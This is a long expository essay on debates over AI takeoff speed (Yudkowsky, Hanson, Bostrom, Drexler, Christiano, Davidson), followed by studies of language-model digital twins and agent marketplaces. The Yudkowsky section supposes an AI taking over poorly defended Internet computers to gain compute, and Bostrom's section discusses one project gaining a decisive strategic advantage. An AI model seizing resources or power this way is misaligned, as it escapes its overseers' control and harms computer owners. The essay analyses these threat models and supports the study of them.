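In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on their blogs over whether machine intelligence would emerge in one sudden jump or many gradual steps. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a later in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected the sudden jump, or "foom", to take hours or weeks and to be confined to one system.

His argument depends on a distinction between improving one's tools and improving one's mind. Natural selection built the human brain. People then used their brains to develop methods such as science, used the methods to gain knowledge, and used the knowledge to build bridges. Each achievement made others easier, but the brain stayed much the same. By contrast, if someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory uses that kind of algorithm, the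 AI can install the new version in itself and start on the next problem as a slightly better thinker.

Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount each year, so her total returns *y* grow in a straight line, *y = mt*. If she reinvests the interest, her returns compound, growing in proportion to what she already has, *dy/dt = my*. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he distrusted extrapolation from the past, when no such feedback had reached the brain. He didn't believe that anyone could solve equations like these to predict a real AI's path.

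Yudkowsky thought the feedback from self-improvement would usually either die out or explode. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster only once. EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few improvements to them and then stalled. A gradual rise at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow possibility he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

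He looked to evolution for evidence that returns would not diminish too early. Human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build things no chimpanzee can. Natural selection produced this difference under roughly constant pressure and without a thousandfold increase in genes. He also thought that an AI might suddenly gain much more computing power. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned, but far less time if it took over poorly defended computers on the Internet or rented more machines. Here the Internet supplies hardware to one mind, whereas Vinge had imagined it as part of the mind.

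Yudkowsky also argued against the idea of intelligence in groups. He pointed out that four chimpanzees do not make a human, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Likewise, a thousand scientists who have collectively read every paper in a field cannot match one who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. This is a real difficulty for the network hypothesis, but it depends on how little people can tell each other in words, and software need not have the same limit.

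The evolutionary evidence is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case. He thought the modest difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees supported his argument well enough, but Hanson replied that a factor of four was not nearly enough to show that natural selection had escaped diminishing returns. Brain size also can't explain the whole gap in ability, because modern humans inherit language, tools and several thousand years of other people's discoveries. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from that inheritance.

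### Hanson's many small insights

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists. A firm called UberTool wants money to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

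Hanson thought that Engelbart, whose computer-assisted meeting had impressed Licklider and Taylor, came closest to such a plan. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

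Hanson listed about fifteen conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race finishes ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors buy parts from each other, follow common standards or learn each other's secrets. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak.

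Yudkowsky replied that the loop in the Engelbart example had been too weak, because better screens and pointers did not change the engineers' brains. He then described the future he thought Hanson expected, admitting that he might have misunderstood it. There would be a large and varied population of AIs, each expert in some field but none better than a person at everything. They would trade knowledge and skills, so the economy as a whole could improve itself even though no single member could. Of the futures described in the debate, this is the closest to a network that becomes superintelligent, though the change would still be fast. Hanson also thought machine intelligence was slightly more likely to arrive first as software copies of human brains, called emulations, than as programmed AI.

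In a post on Econlib, an economics website, one writer agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive in a gradual and decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Yudkowsky doubted that the trade would ever begin. He compared an AI that was humanlike in only one profession to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs, because human skill in, say, biological research draws on abilities that are useful in many other jobs. He also thought that differently designed AIs would struggle to share what they had learned. Even two copies of the same program, if each had formed the concept of an apple independently, would have to work out which of their internal states matched. If AIs can't share their improvements, one system can pull ahead of the others.

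Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many competing designs and later settle on a few. Steam cars and pneumatic mail, for example, once looked like serious contenders. He expected AI to standardise too, which would make sharing easier.

Part of the quarrel was about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that researchers had tested on many cases, in fields such as growth economics, and he distrusted theories invented for one distant event. Yudkowsky asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have kept its old pace if researchers as capable as humans had been running on the chips themselves since 1970. Hanson pointed to his own growth model, which includes computer-based workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made labour cheaper but left out minds that think faster than people. That objection seems fair, because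 the speed of those minds was what they were arguing about. But Yudkowsky had no tested theory to replace the model.

### What the next fifteen years tested

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 forum post, reviews predictions from the debate that events had since tested and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky, however, was right that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a poor route to intelligence, while Hanson had thought it promising. He was also right to expect AI before brain emulations.

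Hanson was more accurate about sharing between AI systems than Yudkowsky, who had expected almost none of it. By 2023 most of the field had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers could help with speech, images and text at once. Engineers routinely reused what one network had learned in another, and could merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

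This sharing supports the idea of a distributed takeoff less than it seems to, because people did it, mostly between projects that published their methods, and projects can choose not to publish. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. A standard design makes a rival's idea easier to copy, but only for someone who knows what the idea is. Cost also limits how far a gain spreads. If only three companies can afford to use it, it hasn't spread far beyond its inventor.

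Trends in computing power also supported Hanson's view that progress came largely from cheaper hardware, which let researchers use old methods on a larger scale. Yudkowsky had guessed that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996. But according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in machine-learning projects doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and nearly always mattered to the results. This makes it hard to believe that somebody could develop a genius program in a basement. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump inside a rich laboratory, which already has the machines and might find a much better way to use them.

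Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was clearly right about how much AI would need existing human knowledge. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. GPT-4, which was far more general, learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

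The forum post's author found it painful to extract clear predictions from 700 pages, but one passage is unusually definite. In it, Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that his analysis should not permit. In one, an AI does little to modify itself, programmers push it to human level, then to the level of a very clever human, then slightly further, and it keeps improving smoothly with no explosion. He conceded that even smooth progress up to average human ability would count somewhat against him. By 2023 researchers were improving AI fairly steadily, but no system was doing most of the research on its successor, so the central disagreement, about what happens once one does, was still untested.

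### Bostrom's ratio and the network path

Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky had all relied on some view of how hard each further improvement would be. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave that quantity a name, recalcitrance, and put it into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. It comes from the project itself, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes most of the effort. After the crossover, optimization power rises as the system improves, and progress speeds up unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, rises at least as fast. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one. Speed mattered to him partly because a fast takeoff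 could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

The ratio helps locate the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky expected the numerator, optimization power, to surge while the denominator, recalcitrance, stayed low. Hanson expected effort from the whole world to outweigh any one system's work on itself. The ratio can't settle the disagreement because nobody can measure recalcitrance, so anyone can explain a disappointing year by saying it was high and a good year by saying it was low.

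Bostrom also took groups more seriously than Yudkowsky had. He distinguished three forms of superintelligence: a mind like ours but much faster, a mind of better quality, and a collective superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many very general fields. It would be strongest on problems that its members can divide into parts and work on separately. Bostrom thought it might eventually become a single mind if its members became more and more tightly connected.

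He considered networks and organisations as one way to get there, since humanity has already gained enormously in collective intelligence through language, writing, printing and better institutions. Better communication, or better ways to detect lies and self-deception, could add to that. He also defended the Internet version against the objection that a mind cannot arise by accident. Many people might spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the rules for how agents interact. The result might have nearly everything a unified web intelligence needed, and adding the last missing ingredient could then bring that intelligence about.

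In that final step, a gradual build-up across the network ends in a sudden event, which is hardly a soft takeoff. Bostrom noted that at this point the path merges with the ordinary attempt to build a general AI.

His objections to this path are mostly about speed. Companies and governments put huge effort into organising themselves better, and he guessed that this raised humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year at most. Organisations also need constant reform just to avoid getting worse. The Internet was developing faster, but he expected progress to become harder once the easy inventions, such as email and search, had been made. He thought networks would probably help people reach superintelligence by some other route, though in the long run they might produce a weak form of it themselves.

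Bostrom couldn't see how better organisation could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, since the humans who run organisations work at human speed. This is probably the book's best argument for connecting networks with soft takeoff, but it applies only as long as people do the work. If a company replaced its clerks, then its analysts, then its managers with software that answers in seconds, it would still be an organisation, and might still be spread across many machines, but it would no longer have to wait for people to make decisions. Being a network would not be enough to keep it slow.

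### Drexler's services

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and questioned whether the advanced system would be a single agent at all. He pointed out that AI development consists of separate jobs, such as proposing a design, gathering data, training the system, testing it and adapting it to a use. Software could take over each job as a service with a limited task, a limited budget and a stopping point. As more of this work was automated, AI would help improve AI, and the improvements would accumulate in the technology as a whole.

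Drexler called the end state comprehensive AI services. "Comprehensive" means that the collection of services can do any task people want done, including creating new services. The collection would have general intelligence in the sense that matters to its customers, although no single service would need general aims or a plan for the world. He argued that a unified agent, even if people could build one, would offer them little of value that the services did not.

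Critics replied that customers would want the agent anyway. A family moving abroad, for example, can use separate services to find a flat, book a removal van, apply for visas and choose a school. But the school depends on the flat, the flat on the salary and the van on the visa date, so someone has to carry information between the services and change the plan when one of them fails. That coordination is much of the work, so an agent that remembers everything and deals with the failures is worth paying for. The writer Gwern Branwen had made a related argument in 2016. He expected agents to beat tools in competition because a tool has to wait for a human to approve each step, and an agent can choose what to learn from.

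A defender of the services model can propose adding a coordinating service on top of the others, with a limited job such as "complete this move by September". The family gets one point of contact, and the specialised work still happens elsewhere. This works well for a move because a move ends, but less well for a digital proxy, whose value comes from what it learns and remembers about its owner over many years and many unrelated tasks.

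The language models of the early 2020s gave each side some evidence. One general model could translate, summarise and write code, whereas a reader of Drexler in 2019 might have expected three separate products. But each conversation was mostly a limited request and reply, and the model had no long project of its own. Drexler's account also leaves open the speed of change, since automated services could improve one another slowly or very quickly, depending on how much each round of research achieves.

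### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

A simple equation shows what that depends on. Let *R* be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research that anyone has done on the system so far, and let *A* be the capability that results. Suppose that

*A = R^r*

Each time *R* doubles, *A* grows by a factor of 2^*r*. So *r* is the number of times that capability doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that the rate of new research is proportional to capability:

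*dR/dt = kA = kR^r*

The constant *k* sets the pace. If *r* is exactly 1, the second equation becomes *dR/dt = kR*, the equation for compound interest, and research and capability both grow exponentially. If *r* is below 1, both keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the equation's solution reaches infinity at a definite date.

Take *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.1 a year, and start with *R* = 1. Then *dR/dt* = 0.1*R*². Dividing both sides by *R*² and integrating from the start gives

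1 − 1/*R* = 0.1*t*, or *R* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)

When *R* is 2, the left side is 0.5, so five years have passed. It reaches 0.9 after nine years, when *R* is 10, and 0.99 after 9.9 years, when *R* is 100. The increase from 10 to 100 therefore takes less than eleven months, compared with five years for the first doubling. The value *r* = 2 is only illustrative, and the table shows how much the result changes with other values of *r* when *k* stays at 0.1.

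| *r* | Years until *R* = 2 | Years until *R* = 10 | Years until *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 21 | 37 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |

The rows are similar for the first few years. Someone who measured progress only up to the first doubling would have trouble telling *r* = 1 from *r* = 1.1, and real measurements are far noisier than these figures.

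Capability rises even more sharply than research when *r* = 2. It is 4 times its starting level after five years, 100 times after nine and 10,000 times after 9.9. A careful forecaster in year five would see that capability had doubled every two and a half years on average. If she extended that trend, she would expect the 10,000-fold level in about year 33, which is 23 years too late. The early arrival would look to her like a huge discontinuity of the kind Grace measures, and she might search for a breakthrough that caused it, even though none occurred and the same rule held throughout the ten years.

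The equation can also be used to test Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. He was right that steady exponential growth needs *r* to be exactly 1. But if the equation is roughly right, he was wrong to suggest that progress must otherwise stall or explode within weeks. At *r* = 1.1, growth eventually runs away, but the first hundredfold increase in research takes 37 years. At *r* = 0.5, that increase takes 180 years, and growth never stops. Many values of *r* would therefore give a takeoff slow enough for people to live through and debate.

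But growth with a gradual shape can still be fast. If *k* were 10 a year instead of 0.1, capability would double about every 25 days even with *r* = 1. Anyone predicting a soft takeoff therefore has to address both *k* and *r*.

In Bostrom's terms, *r* describes recalcitrance. If *r* is above 1, each further unit of research raises capability by more than the last one did, so recalcitrance is falling. If *r* is below 1, recalcitrance is rising, and at exactly 1 it stays the same. The research could be done by a single program working on its own code or by thousands of Drexler's services owned by different firms, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on the equation and still disagree about where the capability would be.

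The equation leaves out a good deal. Real capability can't become infinite, and *r* would probably change as researchers used up the easier ideas. People do much of the research at the start, so the feedback is weak at first. Experiments also need computers and time, so an AI that thinks of a hundred experiments in an afternoon may have to wait months for the results. In 2008 nobody in the debate had a measurement of *r*, though researchers have since tried to estimate it from data on software progress.

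### Christiano's test and Davidson's model

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test for slow takeoff that does not require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. At about 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

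Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some job, someone will usually build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. Likewise, a system that is mediocre at improving AI should exist before one that is superb at it, and people will use the mediocre one. On the jump from chimpanzees to humans, he said that natural selection had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, so a small change could have a large effect on it. AI companies are always trying to make useful systems, so he expected them to find fewer large gains that had been overlooked.

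The most questionable premise is that AI just below some threshold will be nearly as valuable as AI just above it. This is true of many products. A translation program that makes a few more errors is still worth using. But an agent that gets 95% of steps right has only a 36% chance of finishing twenty steps without a mistake, while one that gets 99% right has an 82% chance. A small, smooth improvement in accuracy on each step can therefore make a large difference to whether anyone will trust the agent with the whole job.

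World output also responds slowly and indirectly to advances in AI. Hospitals, builders and government offices may take years to adopt a technology that already works, and a laboratory might keep its best system for internal research. Capability could then rise steeply while output barely moved, and the takeoff would count as fast on Christiano's test even though every measure of AI had improved smoothly.

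A runaway, on the other hand, can count as slow under the test. Suppose world output grew in inverse proportion to the time left before some final date. Each doubling would then take half of the remaining time. The four-year doubling would run from eight years before the end to four years before it, and the one-year doubling from two years before to one year before. The test would classify this growth as slow, even though the world would have only two years between these doublings to prepare for the second. Christiano's test is about whether there will be a large economic warning, and a "slow" result doesn't mean that the transition will take decades.

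Davidson's 2023 model described more concretely how takeoff could be both smooth and short. It measures takeoff from his 20% threshold to AI that could do every cognitive task. In the model, AI can do more tasks as effective compute increases. Effective compute is the computing power used in a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The length of takeoff therefore depends on how much more effective compute is needed to get from 20% to 100% and how fast effective compute grows.

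Davidson thought the distance was roughly a factor of 10,000. Progress speeds up along the way because companies that see AI doing valuable work spend more on chips and training, and because AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. The model treats tasks as imperfect substitutes, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest, and automating half of a laboratory's work doesn't immediately double its speed. Capability never jumps in the model, but Davidson's median estimate for covering that distance was only about three years, and he expected superintelligence to follow, probably within another year.

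Much of this result comes from the distance, which Davidson had little direct evidence for and estimated from indirect clues, such as how ability varies with brain size in animals and how performance on particular tasks improves with more training. If each tenfold increase took the same time, a factor of 100 instead of 10,000 would halve the duration, and a factor of 100 million would double it. In the model, AI is also put to work on each task as soon as it can do it, but in practice a company may lack the data or permission to use it, or may be wary of doing so. These delays would slow the takeoff most in the wider economy and least inside the AI companies, which can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else.

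## 2022 to 2026: models built from the web's text, and models of particular people

### How a model learns from the Web

Companies trained the chatbots that reached a mass public from late 2022 mostly on text that people had put online for other reasons. A company collects an enormous amount of this text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers then processes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program changes the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text.

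Suppose a page contains the words "our dog keeps licking the mirror". If the network processes the text up to "the" and gives "mirror" a probability of 0.01, its penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to about 2.3. To reach a low average penalty over trillions of tokens, the network has to learn spelling, grammar, many facts and a good deal about how people explain things to each other, none of which anyone enters by hand.

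Training a model only to predict text produces a program that continues text, whether or not the continuation is useful. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that recent models also depend on tens of thousands of workers who rate their output. Companies use these ratings to adjust the models further.

Bollen and Heylighen's noun network of 1995 also learned from traces that people left, though it had only about 22,500 adjustable numbers. The bigger difference is that the noun network learned on the Web and changed with every click, while a language model learns in a company's data centre over weeks or months. Its numbers then stay fixed until the company trains it again.

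### Whether the old forecast came true

Vinge suggested in 1993 that large computer networks might wake up together with their users. He was right that the network would matter, because companies had no other source of training text as large as its decades of web pages, forum posts and digitised books. But the intelligence came from separate training runs, each controlled by one company, and not from the Web itself becoming intelligent. It is stored in a file that the company can copy.

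If a model still answers after someone disconnects it from the Internet, the Internet supplied its training text but isn't part of the system that answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for example, describes a model of public opinion that runs on a laptop and doesn't need a provider's servers.

Bostrom's account of the Internet path fits a little better. He imagined many people improving the Web for years until somebody added the missing ingredient. Large-scale training could count as that ingredient, since it turned decades of accumulated text into something that could hold a conversation. But this happened inside a few companies, which chose the text, hired the raters and decided how the model should behave. Writers and distributors have always quarrelled over who profits from information, and Farrell and colleagues worry that this centralised ownership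 may let the models' owners keep most of the benefit.

### Models as social technologies

Farrell and his co-authors argue that it is a mistake to treat large models primarily as intelligent agents. They point out that societies have always relied on systems that compress information. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less flour without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a war. An election result summarises millions of opinions, and bureaucratic categories summarise whole populations. All these summaries lose detail, and nobody can work back from them to what each person knew.

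On this view, a large model summarises written culture much as a price summarises the flour market. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. Unlike a library catalogue, the model can also rework what it has summarised, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, wrote on his website that language models are more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

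They don't call large models agents because the models only sample and generate text and images, while people and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. They argue that making the models bigger won't change this, but that the models might affect society as much as print or markets have. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore expect a slow transformation through networks and still deny that it ends in a superintelligence.

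### Weyl's ancient superintelligence

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, uses many of the same examples to reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette article *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that no person can do alone. He suggested that AI is another way to map and extend human relationships.

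One of his examples was Kaizen, a system that Japanese industry adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers got better at improving their own step. No line worker could learn everything about making a car, so somebody had to guess which information mattered most.

Weyl argued from this that if engineers separate a digital system from people, it becomes less useful and loses the feedback that would keep it stable. According to the abstract of the Berkman Klein Center talk *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, people should try to become a "collectively self-aware global superintelligence" together with their machines and environment. This is close to Vinge's Internet trajectory, but Weyl treats it as something to design, while Vinge treats it as something that might happen.

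### What these views leave open

The best reply accepts that the models' knowledge is social but denies that this determines what they can do. People also get most of their knowledge from their culture, and it doesn't stop them from acting. A model that only answers questions may well resemble a catalogue, but once someone gives it tools and a goal and lets it run, it can make an offer and, if that fails, try a lower price. Agents did this in Anthropic's market experiment of December 2025 without asking anyone for approval.

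Farrell and colleagues conceded that artificial systems might one day have the capacities they listed, but judged in March 2025 that all such systems were still very far from having them. That judgment is about the state of the technology, so evidence can overturn it. Farrell and Shalizi's later essay *AI as Social Technology* calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making, which sounds like a claim that no evidence could overturn. They could still reply that people supply the goals and build the software that keeps an agent running. That is true of nearly all present agents, but it doesn't show that an agent cannot effectively pursue goals that people gave it.

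A different difficulty with Weyl's view is that Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as one that vastly exceeds any existing system, so no existing corporation can qualify. Weyl can define the word differently, but that doesn't answer the old worry about systems that could replace people. A corporation can't copy itself overnight, and it couldn't think without its staff. Still, Weyl's advice about feedback doesn't depend on the definition, and the experiments on proxies give some reason to take it seriously.

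### A thousand interviews

The Web contains a lot about what people in general say and do, but very little about what price a particular woman would accept for her old bicycle. Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER was supposed to know things like that about its owner. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an ambitious early test of whether a language model could learn them.

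A survey firm recruited American adults in the summer of 2024, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race, region and education. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, so the researchers couldn't shape the questions to suit their own tests. It first asked for the person's life story, and in each interview it added about 82 follow-up questions of its own to the 99 in the script. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

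The researchers simulated each person with the same language model, GPT-4o, by putting that person's whole transcript into the prompt and telling the model to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulations then took the same tests: 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes; a 44-item personality questionnaire; five games about sharing or risking money; and five published experiments. The participants repeated all the tests two weeks later, and 1,052 finished both rounds.

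### Why the score is a ratio

Park and colleagues' best-known result is that the simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. A participant with average results gives the same answer to 144 of the 177 questions the second time, or 81%. Her simulation matches 122 of her original answers, or 69%. Dividing 122 by 144 gives 0.85.

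The division is there because some answers aren't stable. If a person agreed with a statement in June and disagreed with it two weeks later, a simulation that got her June answer wrong did no worse than she did at repeating it. Without the division, a model would score badly on people who often change their minds, however well it simulated them.

A ratio of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. Picking answers at random would score 0.33. A prompt that gave only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 102 correct answers for the average participant. The two-hour interview therefore added roughly 20 correct answers out of 177.

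A person's own consistency is also not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Someone who randomly answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time will repeat her own answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

The other tests gave mixed results. On personality, the simulations reached a normalised correlation of 0.80. In the money games it was 0.66, and simulations based on interviews did not have a significantly lower average error than those based on basic demographic facts. Of the five experimental effects tested, the simulations reproduced the same four that the participants showed, but exaggerated their size. In an experiment on power and trust, the simulated effect was nine times the human one.

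### Twins of two thousand people

A group largely based at Columbia University got much less encouraging results. Toubia and colleagues had collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans and published them as *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins. The questions covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and well-known biases, and took each person nearly two and a half hours. In a first test against answers the researchers had held back, the twins scored 0.88 on the same kind of ratio, slightly above Park's figure.

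Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics from luxury goods and privacy to hiring by algorithm. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers registered all 164 outcomes in advance. To create each twin, they prompted GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers, along with the new questions.

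They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the range, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's scores and their twins' scores for each outcome, which shows whether people who scored high had twins that scored high.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
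|---|---|---|
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person improved its accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about her, and by almost nothing over one given her age, income, religion and similar details. The correlation improved more, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

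The extra information does help with ranking. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. The full record then puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by a point.

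### Why the results differ so much

Much of the gap arises because Park's group correlated each person's answers with her simulation's across many questions, while Peng's group correlated people's answers with their simulations' across many people, one question at a time. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 7, 5 and 1, and Ben answers them with 6, 4 and 2. A model that gives everybody 6, 4 and 1 correlates at above 0.99 with each of them, because both give their highest and lowest answers to the same questions. Across people it has no correlation, because on each question it gives them both the same answer.

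The better measure depends on the use. The first may be enough for a novelist who wants a believable American, but for a proxy that acts for Ann, the differences between her and Ben matter most.

The tests also differed in how familiar their material was. A language model has probably seen many published results from the General Social Survey and from famous experiments. Peng and colleagues found a sign of this in the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly invented one. The 0.88 from the earlier test came mostly from well-known material, which makes it less impressive.

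Park and colleagues tested whether interviews reveal more than questionnaires in a late-2026 revision of their study, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by running their participants' data through a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on interviews did as well on the General Social Survey as those based on survey answers. Using both together added about three percentage points.

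### What the 2026 studies add

The revision confirms part of Peng's criticism and narrows the rest. When Park and colleagues gave the new model only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, 75% of the time, and the person's own answers 61% of the time. When they gave it the interview and the survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. So with enough relevant information, a simulation can get closer to the individual than to the generic simulation, at least on attitudes.

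They also checked whether the interviews already contained the survey answers. They compared every survey item with every interview question and dropped 27 items that overlapped. The interviews still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining items, and the answer to about four in ten more could be inferred from them. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half or so, the interviews gave the model no specific evidence.

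The money games produced the most disappointing results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. No amount of interview or survey material helped. What people say about their values apparently reveals less about how they handle money than about how they answer other questions.

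There is reason for some caution about both Park's and Peng's results. Park and two of his co-authors co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, between the original data collection and the revision. Peng's group tested one main way of building twins, though they also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), which reuses the Twin-2K data, warns against treating such correlations as a limit on every possible twin. It adds that human answers are noisy, so even a perfect model of a person would not match them perfectly.

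The same study examines whether twins can save researchers money, and the possible savings are small. Combining twins' predictions with real answers can cut the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, that is 4%, so a survey that needs 1,000 people would still need about 960.

Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. The laptop model of European opinion used no interviews or individual records, and it got the direction of differences between groups right in 84% of cases, against 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On survey questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the answers would have to move to another option for its predictions to match the real results, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used for every group. A company that only wants to know what young Spaniards think of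 a policy may have little need for a twin of any particular Spaniard. Modelling individuals has to be justified by tasks where the particular person matters, such as acting on that person's behalf.

### Agents that bargain for people

An agent that trades for someone has to find out what she wants and then get it from agents with different goals. Researchers at Microsoft built a test environment for this, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which customers' agents and businesses' agents search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are synthetic. Because the researchers specified what each customer wants, they can calculate how much she gains from a purchase. They can also try to manipulate the agents without hurting anybody.

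For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about which belongings they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Claude agents acting for the employees then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, with no human intervention after the start. In the market whose deals were to be honored, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

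Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and the participants didn't know this. Because the assignment was random and the same people and goods appeared in every market, Anthropic could compare the two models fairly directly.

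People with Opus, the better model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. The two average price advantages add up to about $5, a quarter of the mean price of $20. Most of this advantage is a transfer from one owner to another. Some of the additional deals may have created value, but others may have been deals that Haiku's users missed.

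The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant an even deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction, so the finding about perception is much less certain than the price figures.

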